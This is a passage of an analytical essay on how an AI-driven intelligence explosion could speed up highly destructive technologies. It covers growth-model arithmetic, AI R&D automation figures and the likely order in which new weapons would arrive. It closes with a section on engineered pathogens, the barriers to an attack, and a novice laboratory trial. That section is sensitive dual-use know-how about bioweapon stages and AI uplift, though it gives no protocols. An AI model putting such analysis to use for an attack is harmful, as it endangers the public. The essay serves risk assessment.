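# Preparing for an intelligence explosion: the risk from highly destructive technologies

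## The argument in outline and where it came from

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI that does AI research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The British statistician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965, and much of the writing since then has been about whether people could keep control of the resulting machines. A separate worry is what those machines would invent. If AI did most of the world's research, decades of technological progress might happen in a few years, and some of the new technologies could cause a global catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.

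In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue for taking an intelligence explosion seriously. MacAskill is a moral philosopher, and they wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to handle very fast AI progress. They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century and say it may well begin within a decade. New weapons are one of the ten problems they list, which they discuss in little more than two pages.

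Spelled out, the argument about weapons has six premises:

1. AI systems come to do most research (see "How automated research could speed up technology").
2. Technological progress then speeds up across many fields, perhaps to a century's worth in ten years (see the same section).
3. Some of the new technologies are very destructive (see "Engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria", "Drones, nuclear arsenals and the growth of industry" and "Cyber weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and unforeseen weapons"), and some state or group might use them (see "Why states or small groups might use such weapons").
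4. Institutions and defences do not speed up as much (see "Whether defences keep up and whether speed raises total risk").
5. The yearly risk of global catastrophe therefore rises (see the same section as for premise 4).
6. Some preparation has to start now, before more capable AI can help with it (see "What cannot be left to later AI").

Premise 5 claims only that faster progress raises the yearly risk of catastrophe. Suppose a century of progress at the ordinary pace carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, or roughly 0.1% a year. If the same progress takes ten years and the total risk stays at 10%, the yearly risk is about 1%, ten times higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the increase to be significant and to last many years, but they give no figure, and they say explicitly that they are not arguing fast progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate. Whether speed also adds to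 the total risk is a harder question, and the answer depends largely on premise 4.

### Three explosions

An intelligence explosion produces more and better AI, so research effort, the quantity of thinking devoted to research, no longer depends on how many people do research. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure research effort in equivalent human researchers and imagine starting with 100,000 expert-level AI researchers. After seven doublings, that number would exceed the world's roughly ten million human researchers. Human parity is the point at which AI systems together contribute as much research effort as all human researchers.

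A technology explosion is a large, sustained rise in the general rate of technological progress, driven by research done by AI. It begins when AI systems work on chemistry, engineering or biology as well as on AI. It does not require a runaway loop in which AI keeps making itself smarter. A reader of the forum announcement of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asked how a technology explosion could happen without one, and Moorhouse answered with a narrower definition. A software feedback loop exists if doubling the cognitive effort spent on AI research more than doubles the output, so that progress keeps accelerating for a time. Even without such a loop, and even if AI never became cleverer than people, the amount of research done by AI would still grow much faster than the human research workforce does. The paper puts the odds of such a loop at roughly even, so it matters that the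 argument about weapons does not depend on one.

An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once robots and AI can build more factories and robots with little human labour. At present, the stock of machines does not multiply by itself because there are soon too few people to operate the extra machines. Faster robotics research would loosen that limit and let factories build more factories. This growth would also speed up AI progress, because new power stations and chip plants would make it possible to run more AI.

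Each of these links can fail separately. Robots might stay clumsy for years after AI surpasses human biologists. That would delay the building of vast arsenals much more than the creation of a new pathogen.

### A century in ten years

To convey the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine everything that people discovered and built between 1925 and 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes late in 1925 and the moon landing in mid-1929. They put about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb, though the real gap of some 2,400 days, from December 1938 to July 1945, would shrink to about 240. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which took thirteen days in 1962, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

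Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the real negotiations and later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours, the course they chose would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one person's recollection, but few people were better placed to judge.

The paper points out a limitation of these figures. They describe a uniform speed-up, in which people would also think ten times as fast and the same events would happen in the same order. In a February 2025 interview, *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, MacAskill calls it a philosophical question whether such a world would differ meaningfully from the real one.

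Problems arise when technology speeds up but people do not. The paper illustrates this with another version of its thought experiment, in which technology advances at its ordinary pace from 1925 to 2025 but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Governments then have about a tenth of the waking time to understand the hydrogen bomb and agree on what to do about it. In a real technology explosion, a missile crisis might still take thirteen days, since diplomats would talk and sleep much as they do now, but a rival's next weapon would be ready sooner.

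Official scheduling is also slow. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the results of the final trials came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this was partly because a rule required the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

Research would speed up unevenly, because mathematics, computer science and computational biology can advance a long way through reasoning and simulation, while drug development has to wait for trials in people. Medicines could therefore fall behind threats that don't need to pass trials. The paper says AI advisers might help leaders a good deal, but its authors expect human brains and institutional schedules to keep limiting how fast anyone can make good decisions.

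### Two routes to catastrophe

A highly destructive technology is one whose use could cause a global catastrophe, even if no one built it as a weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse see two ways a technology explosion could bring such a catastrophe closer.

An intelligence explosion could add to humanity's destructive power. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" gives as examples engineered pathogens, swarms of small armed drones, nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's, and atomically precise manufacturing, in which proposed machines would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions.

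It could also make people more likely to use the destructive power they have. Nuclear states deter one another through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a first attack. A state with missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation could strike first without fear, and a rival that expected those defences might attack before they were ready. The paper also describes Thucydides' Trap, in which a leading power might go to war because it expects a rival to overtake it. Both scenarios could happen with existing warheads, without any new weapon of mass destruction.

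The two effects multiply, because expected harm in a year is roughly the chance of use times the harm done, so doubling both quadruples it. They also overlap more than the paper's layout suggests. The paper lists cheaper gene synthesis under destructive power, but much of the danger there comes from lower demands on skill and money, which let more people attempt what only a few could before and so raise the chance that somebody does. Both of the paper's examples of use concern states, but the fear of small groups has a longer history in this debate.

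### From Good to the 2025 paper

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He expected it to be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, later recast the idea as a question about cognitive reinvestment, or how much further intelligence grows when each gain is used to produce the next.

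The part about weapons came from a different source, Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, compared the weapons of the 20th century with what genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might bring. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programmes had tended to be large. He argued that the new technologies would require neither large facilities nor rare materials, so individuals and small groups could do what had once taken a government. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis later generalised the fear. Joy thought self-replication made the danger worse, because an engineered organism can copy itself, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also noted that companies were developing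 these technologies for profit and had no commercial reason to publicise the dangers.

Physicists had persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might not work soon, or at all. Then in 1999 a colleague told him that molecular electronics was practical, and he came to think that a breakthrough to assemblers, machines that build things at the molecular level, was quite likely within 20 years. That breakthrough did not come. His point about who could do the damage does not depend on the forecast, but its failure is a reason to be cautious about predicting when any particular weapon will arrive.

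Martin Rees, a British cosmologist, made a similar case to a wider public. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003), he warned that 21st-century technology might threaten civilisation. His personal judgement, given in his book *Our Final Century*, was that present civilisation had no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving to 2100. Sir Crispin Tickell doubted that figure in *A darker future for our pale blue dot* and professed greater faith in human ingenuity, "at least once the problems are recognised". A technology explosion would make that condition harder to meet, because recognising a problem takes time.

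In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The 2025 paper combined these ideas and shortened the timetable. On its account, dangers that Rees had spread over a century might arrive within about ten years of human parity.

### Grand challenges, and why alignment is only one of them

MacAskill and Moorhouse wanted a wider category than Ord's. They call a development a grand challenge if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. The scale has immediate, painless human extinction at the bottom. At the top is a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works with everyone else towards the best outcome. If *A* and *B* are two ways of handling the development, the condition is

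|EV(*A*) − EV(*B*)| ≥ 0.001 × (V(best) − V(extinction)),

where EV is expected value and V is value. Suppose the future that people can expect, if humanity survives, lies halfway up the scale. A weapon whose mishandling adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of extinction then costs 0.002 × 0.5, or 0.001, and just qualifies.

Ord's definition would exclude some things that count as grand challenges, such as a regime that permanently seizes 1% of all resources, or a stable world dictatorship that a revolution could in principle overthrow but almost certainly would not. The definition of a grand challenge also doesn't require concern for the distant future, since someone who values only the next few decades can apply the test to those decades. Nobody can measure the quantities in the formula, and people with different values would fill them in differently, so it is mainly useful for specifying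 how large a problem must be to count. A technology that could cause extinction counts even if the probability that it will do so is very small.

Besides highly destructive technologies, the list includes AI takeover, concentrated power, the lock-in of values, AI agents and digital minds, the governance of space, new competitive pressures, damage to collective reasoning, the sharing of abundance, and problems nobody has foreseen. The length of the list is part of the argument, because many people who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) think the outcome depends only on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They believe that AI will take over if alignment fails, making the other problems irrelevant, and will solve those problems if alignment succeeds.

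That reasoning has a gap when applied to weapons. An aligned AI does what somebody wants, and MacAskill says in the *"century in a decade"* interview that a perfectly aligned AI could still do all sorts of very harmful things. A government that wanted a new weapon would get better help from an obedient AI than from a disobedient one. A weapon may also arrive before the AI that could defend against it, which limits deferral, the policy of leaving a problem for later, more capable AI to solve.

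MacAskill and Moorhouse regard the risk of AI takeover as still much too neglected, and they leave it aside mainly because others have covered it well. They object to treating takeover risk in isolation. They point out that most of the problems of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines, and that a remedy for one danger can worsen another. For instance, merging all advanced AI development into a single project would reduce the competition that tempts developers to cut corners on safety, but it could also leave a very small group of people in control of whatever the project invented.

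## How automated research could speed up technology

A technology explosion takes more than a large number of AI researchers. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and discoveries get harder once somebody has made the easy ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with an equation from growth economics:

growth of technology = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, which economists usually measure as total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. *S* is research effort, and α is a scaling constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated research, and β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find.

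If λ were 1, a hundred times as many researchers would make a hundred times as much progress in a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make only about thirty times as much. They follow the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who assumed this value because the historical record does not easily separate the effect of researchers duplicating each other's work from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. The value may be too low for AI. The economists Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent duplication to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expanded, and adding copies of an AI system would not lower average ability.

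Bloom's team estimated that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept advancing at roughly the same rate. If λ is 0.75, their data imply a β of about 2.4. This means that once productivity has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes about nine times as many researchers.

On an ordinary path, where the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, productivity growth settles at λ/β times that rate, or 0.75 ÷ 2.4 × 4% = 1.25% a year. A century of such growth multiplies productivity by about 3.5, so in this model "a century in a decade" means a 3.5-fold rise within ten years. This measure is coarse because productivity statistics lump together improvements in all kinds of technology, from household appliances to weapons.

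### How much research effort a century takes

For technology to advance ten times faster, research effort first has to jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by about 29, so the total increase is 21.5 × 29, or a little over 600-fold. If effort climbs steadily instead of jumping at the start, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that it has to double roughly every year, which is about a thousandfold increase over the decade.

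"Preparing for an Intelligence Explosion" estimates that the number of AI researchers of a given quality could grow 25-fold a year. In early 2025, the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together these made training more than ten times as effective each year. The paper assumes that developers could turn all of that gain into cheaper AI, and prices roughly support this. A model that reached a given score on a broad knowledge test cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in late 2022 and about $0.04 less than three years later. Computing power for running models was growing too, by about 2.5-fold a year, and multiplying that by ten gives the 25-fold estimate.

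The paper then describes two scenarios for the decade after human parity. In the conservative scenario, AI reaches parity only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and there is no software feedback loop. In the aggressive scenario, AI reaches parity soon and the feedback loop occurs.

| Yearly growth after human parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | none | 2x |
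| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5x | 5x |
| Compute for running AI | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | 5x | 25x |
| AI research effort over ten years | about 10^7 | about 10^14 |

In the conservative case, solving the equation in yearly steps gives about a fiftyfold rise in productivity within ten years, which would take over 300 years at the ordinary rate. Solving it for continuous growth doesn't change the conclusion, but it lowers the rise to about 33-fold, or 280 years, and raises the increase required for a century of progress from about a thousandfold to about 2,700-fold.

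The paper's figures for its conservative case are also inconsistent. Its summary of the argument gives a ten-billion-fold increase in AI research capability, but its table gives ten-million-fold. The table's figure must be right, since it is the product of the inputs. The mistake does not defeat the argument, because MacAskill and Moorhouse, allowing for complications, need only a 10,000-fold increase. Ten million is a thousand times larger than that, though the text implies a margin of a million.

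### Waiting for experiments

The equation covers only the thinking involved in research and leaves out physical requirements, such as reagents for chemistry and patients for drug development. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two ways to include these requirements, both in footnotes.

The milder version splits research effort into cognitive work, *C*, and physical labour and equipment, *P*:

S = C^0.7 · P^0.3

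The cognitive share of 0.7 comes from US figures in which labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending. If AI multiplies *C* while laboratories and the manual work done in them stay the same, the initial jump in thinking needed for a tenfold speed-up rises from 21.5-fold to about 80-fold. The increase needed over the whole decade is nearly 10,000-fold, which happens to match MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance. A steady climb without the initial jump needs an increase of about 80,000-fold, which exceeds their allowance but is still far below ten million.

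Even this version assumes that thinking can substitute for experiments indefinitely, though imperfectly. A more pessimistic version, which MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Phil Trammell, drops that assumption. In this version, AI researchers first do the work that can be done in parallel. As their numbers grow, less of that work remains, and progress eventually has to wait for experiments that must be run one after another. The rate of progress then rises with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort raises it by the same amount.

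In this logarithmic version, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about thirteen times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear", especially since this version ignores that new ideas get harder to find. The result is even weaker than their footnote implies, because progress reaches thirteen times the ordinary speed only at the end of the decade. The average is about seven times the ordinary speed, which gives about 70 years of progress.

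The table below gives the years of ordinary progress that each version packs into the ten years after human parity, calculated for continuous growth.

| Version of the model | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Thought alone | 280 | 660 |
| Fixed laboratories and physical labour | 170 | 430 |
| Logarithmic, with ideas getting no harder | 70 | 130 |

The paper has several replies to the worry about experiments. Overall progress is an average, so fast fields can make up for slow ones, although a footnote adds the caveat that a sector may shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive. AI could reanalyze old data and replace some experiments with simulations. If laboratory time became the scarce resource, it would make sense to devote millions of years of AI thinking to choosing and designing each experiment. There would also be strong reasons to build more laboratories,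 with people and later robots doing the work.

These are good reasons to doubt that laboratories would stay fixed, but they don't show which curve is right. Bloom's data cover a twentyfold rise in the number of researchers, and the conservative case extends the pattern to a ten-million-fold rise, where nobody has any observations. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. That judgement seems reasonable, but it is less secure than their margin of a thousand makes it look.

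However, the argument about weapons can hold even if progress is slower. If seventy years of progress happened in ten, new weapons would still arrive about seven times as fast as governments are used to.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Both cases above start when AI reaches parity with humans. Whether AI research can accelerate itself will partly determine how soon that happens and how fast AI improves afterwards.

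Many technologies help to improve themselves without causing runaway progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first commercially successful plain-paper copier, released in 1959. It presumably helped Xerox's engineers develop the next copier a little faster, but the effect faded almost at once.

The growth equation shows how AI might differ from a photocopier in its effect on research. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that doubling it doubles the research effort, *S*, that AI can supply. Better software then speeds up progress by raising *S*, but it also slows progress by using up the easy ideas. Progress accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1. Researchers call this ratio *r*, the returns to research effort. With the paper's parameters for the whole economy, *r* is only about 0.3.

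It may be higher for AI software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates for three subfields of AI with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. All of them wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. The paper is not fully independent of the 2025 paper, because Tom Davidson of Forethought is one of the 22, and MacAskill and Moorhouse took their even odds of a software feedback loop from work by Davidson, MacAskill and a third colleague.

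The 22 authors calculate that if AI research became fully automated and returns stayed in that range, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's speed would then take five weeks. The remaining condition is that no new bottleneck appears in computing power, data or anything else, according to *A year of AI progress may be compressed into five weeks* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina.

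In a rough calculation, the time it takes for progress to become ten times as fast depends heavily on the starting point. The calculation assumes that software is improving threefold a year when full automation begins, and it ignores duplication of effort. With *r* at 1.9, the tenfold speedup takes about 1.7 years. With *r* at 1.2, it takes almost five years. If automation doubles the pace of research on the first day, the times fall to about nine months and a little over two years. A year and a half is therefore plausible, provided that automation brings a substantial boost at the outset or returns are near the top of the range.

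The estimates of *r* are uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they rest on weak data and that *r* could be above or below 1. Counting published papers to measure research effort misses ideas that cross over from other fields, or from universities to companies. The post recommends targeted experiments. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, an earlier attempt to model the loop, complained that half of the inputs to one key estimate were guesses by five laboratory employees.

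In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and eight other economists examine when AI systems could keep accelerating AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They object that some writers have treated full automation of AI research as sufficient. In their models, sustained acceleration also depends on elasticities, which measure how strongly each input affects the result. If returns to further research are low enough, a fully automated laboratory would speed up once and then slow down. Two of the economists work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), they explain that they want to know whether forecasts of AI capabilities should include an acceleration.

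Physical limits apply here too, because developers can copy an AI researcher but not a data centre. Dong Jing's *"AI godfather" Hinton's first RSI paper* (2026) reports that, according to Chan and colleagues, training a frontier model may take more than three months however many AI researchers are available, and high-quality natural data will probably fall short of training needs after 2028. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows mathematically that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the gap between one generation of AI and the next shrinks towards zero. A fixed three-month training run would rule that out, but progress could still be ten times as fast as today's, since many software improvements don't require a new training run.

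The 22 authors think the productivity gains from automation have not yet crossed the threshold for an intelligence explosion. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they call an explosion far from certain.

### What AI companies report

According to the summary of the 22-author paper published by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that staff copied short snippets of code from a chatbot until 2025, and that a year later coding agents were writing and editing entire files. By May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, compared with a few per cent at the start of 2025.

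Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI had led, so the 26% is a self-assessment. It is also a poor measure of speed. If the share measures researchers' time and AI does its part instantly, people still have 74% of the work to do, and the laboratory moves at most 1.35 times as fast. By the same calculation, moving ten times as fast would require AI to do 90% of the work, and the last tenth may well be the hardest to hand over. Sina reports that Chan and colleagues think choosing a research direction is especially hard to automate, because no test quickly shows whether the choice was right.

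OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion but have a similar weakness, since they measure what goes into research rather than how much comes out. By mid-August, its research department was using about 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for each day of human work. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August.

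METR tried to measure the output using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors had made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further one per cent took about 16 hours of work, much of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a version from March 2026, which people had already optimised heavily, and up to $10,000 each in computing power. The models made only small contributions.

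*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers a way to interpret such results by comparing an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples by clearing the low branches. The agent looks very capable on a neglected problem but finds little to improve on one that experts have worked on for years. AI could therefore take over a large share of a company's tasks while people still made the discoveries that set its pace. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technologist Ramez Naam likewise read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

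These readings describe the systems of 2026, and AI is becoming more capable. In 2023, AI systems could reliably manage only tasks of a few seconds, but they now complete some research tasks that take specialists hours or days. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out some months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

Specialists still disagree about what would follow if AI research were automated. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The staff see more of the newest systems, but they also have more incentive to believe in them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held an expert workshop on the same question. Its report, *When AI Builds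 AI*, describes no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or level off, and adds that new data may not settle the matter. Anyone who waits for clear evidence before preparing may therefore not get it.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against the idea of a sudden transformation. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people and organisations to adopt the products. They argue that each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

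They are also sceptical that more research means faster discovery. The number of AI papers has grown enormously, but much of the field works on whichever ideas are fashionable. And much useful knowledge comes only from trying things in the world, which even a faster thinker would have to do.

Much of this is persuasive as a forecast about the economy, but it applies less well to weapons, because a weapon can do damage without first spreading through society. Hospitals may take twenty years to reorganise around AI, while a military programme with a few hundred staff could do so in months and ignore the safety rules that slow other organisations. AI laboratories have already shown that small, motivated organisations can change their habits quickly, though their work is unusually easy to automate because nearly all of it happens on computers.

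The point about learning from the world is harder to answer, because it is the same experiment bottleneck and it slows weapons programmes as well as hospitals. MacAskill and Moorhouse would reply that abundant thinking makes each experiment more informative. That is true up to a limit, but nobody knows where the limit is. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how much a field depends on trial and error, progress in that field may never approach ten times its ordinary speed. How much this delays new weapons depends on the field.

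### Which technologies would come first

Fields that rely on reasoning and simulation would advance faster than those that depend on physical trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse count theoretical economics among the fast fields and expect simulation to replace many experiments in synthetic biology, biochemistry, materials science and robotics. Drug development would lag, and so would high-energy physics, which needs particle accelerators that take years to build.

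AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows both the promise and the limits of simulation. Researchers have used it to predict more than 200 million protein structures. By the 2025 paper's estimate, laboratories working at their current rate would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. But AlphaFold mainly predicts a protein's final shape, and drug developers still need experiments to learn details of how the protein behaves. A sudden increase in designs can leave laboratories with a longer backlog of tests.

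This suggests a rough order in which new weapons would arrive. Cyber weapons would probably come first, because an AI system can write and test code entirely on computers, and AI companies are automating programming before almost anything else. Engineered pathogens would come later. Much of the design work could speed up early, but somebody still has to make an organism and test whether it behaves as predicted. Its makers would not need large-scale production, though, because a pathogen copies itself. Drone swarms and much larger nuclear arsenals rely on existing technology, and how soon they arrive depends mainly on how fast factories can grow. Atomically precise manufacturing would probably come last, because turning the proposal into working machines would take a long series of physical experiments.

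The order could easily change. A technology that is almost ready when the speed-up begins needs little extra research, and one that looks suited to simulation may turn out to depend on a single slow measurement. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a lag of a few years between the growth of AI research effort and the first results. This lag could differ between fields. In biology, it depends largely on how much of the work still has to happen at a laboratory bench.

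## Engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria

Biology comes near the top of most lists of future weapons because a contagious pathogen spreads from person to person. A very small amount can therefore cause harm on several continents. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* estimates that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, after Europeans carried it to a population with no immunity.

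The equipment is also cheap compared with that of a nuclear programme. In 2017, scientists rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people, from DNA they bought for about $100,000. A growing part of biology is reading, planning and computing, which AI can already help with. Vaccine research benefits from the same cheap equipment, purchased DNA and AI help, so governments can't simply close the field down.

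Yet biological attacks are very rare. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, but the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Part of the reason must be that hardly anyone wants to carry out such an attack, and the rest is that it is difficult to do.

### Between an intention and a pandemic

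Someone who wanted to start a pandemic would have to know what to do, obtain the materials, do the work by hand, test whether the result behaved as intended, and release it so that it spread.

AI helps most directly by providing knowledge. Chatbots can gather scattered findings and explain them to someone who wouldn't have known what to search for. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, told Transformer that this is starkly different from hunting for the pieces yourself. Chatbots can only pass on facts that have already been discovered, but in a technology explosion AI systems would be discovering new ones.

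The need to obtain materials is a different sort of barrier. Research may make materials cheaper, but somebody still has to sell and ship them, and sellers can check orders and customers. The strength of this barrier therefore depends more on the rules for selling materials than on scientific progress.

Biologists learn much of their hands-on skill in the lab from people who already have it. An AI adviser could help when an experiment fails, and automated laboratories might eventually make that skill unnecessary, though their owners could refuse to do the work.

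Testing is probably the barrier that AI would lower least. Computers can predict the shape of a protein, but predicting how a new organism would spread among people is much harder, and only an outbreak would fully show it. Anyone who skipped testing would be relying on an untried design to work the first time. The need for testing protects only against new organisms, because the effects of known pathogens are already known.

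Release can also go wrong. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway, though its original plan might have killed hundreds or thousands. The comparison with pathogens is loose, because sarin is a chemical and doesn't spread from person to person, but the cult largely failed after succeeding in the laboratory. Götting points out that most tests of AI systems cover laboratory work, and that researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well.

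An attacker has to get past every barrier, so the chances multiply. If a group has a 50% chance at each of the five barriers, its chance of getting past all of them is about 3%. Perfect knowledge would remove one barrier and raise that to about 6%, while raising the chance at each barrier from 50% to 70% would raise it to about 17%. These numbers are invented, and real barriers are not independent, since a group that is good at one kind of work is often good at another. But they suggest that a little help with every barrier could matter more than complete help with one.

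### Novices, experts and new kinds of organism

Warnings about AI and biology often conflate three claims: that AI will let novices do what trained biologists can already do, that it will let experts do what nobody can do yet, and that future research will create organisms unlike anything in nature, regardless of who carries it out.

The evidence for each is different because uplift depends on what a person already knows. Uplift is how much an AI system raises someone's chance of completing a dangerous task, compared with the tools they already had. A clear explanation of a standard method might greatly improve a novice's chances but give a virologist no help. Specialised design software can greatly help an expert but be useless to a novice. For example, a Transformer reporter with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a familiar protein in the AlphaFold database and soon got lost in the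 results.

Chatbots spread existing skills to more people, while biological design tools extend what skilled people can do. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects the two to merge over the next few years, as AI agents run the specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. Novices could then use the tools, though they might not recognise a bad result.

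Chatbot tests cannot show whether an entirely new kind of organism could survive and spread, because that depends on chemistry and ecology. A trial in which every novice failed would also give no reassurance about what a well-funded state laboratory could do.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

The best evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

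Both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Three of the tasks made up the core sequence, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without AI (6.6%) completed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the comparison is not very informative. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12% in a separate survey.

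AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Pooling the results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Under their model, the probability that AI helped is about 85%. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned in advance.

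A 1.4-fold improvement at every stage equals the change from 50% to 70% in the invented example, which made overall success more than five times as likely. The trial shows no sign of gains compounding like that. If they had compounded across the three core tasks, people with AI would have completed the sequence almost three times as often as people without it. They completed it 0.79 times as often, and the upper limit of the 95% interval was 2.62.

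The researchers made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks and letting people do them separately, so the trial did not test whether a novice could set up a working laboratory. But the participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

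Four new frontier models also came out while the trial was running, according to a post by one of its organisers (METR, 2026). The organiser says the results led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, but stresses that the trial directly tested only what novices could do. A trial of expert teams working on new designs would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define and the research needs closer oversight.

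The Boston trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and its organiser would like such trials to run every six months. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial using 2026 models, so the most direct evidence about novices is more than a year old.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

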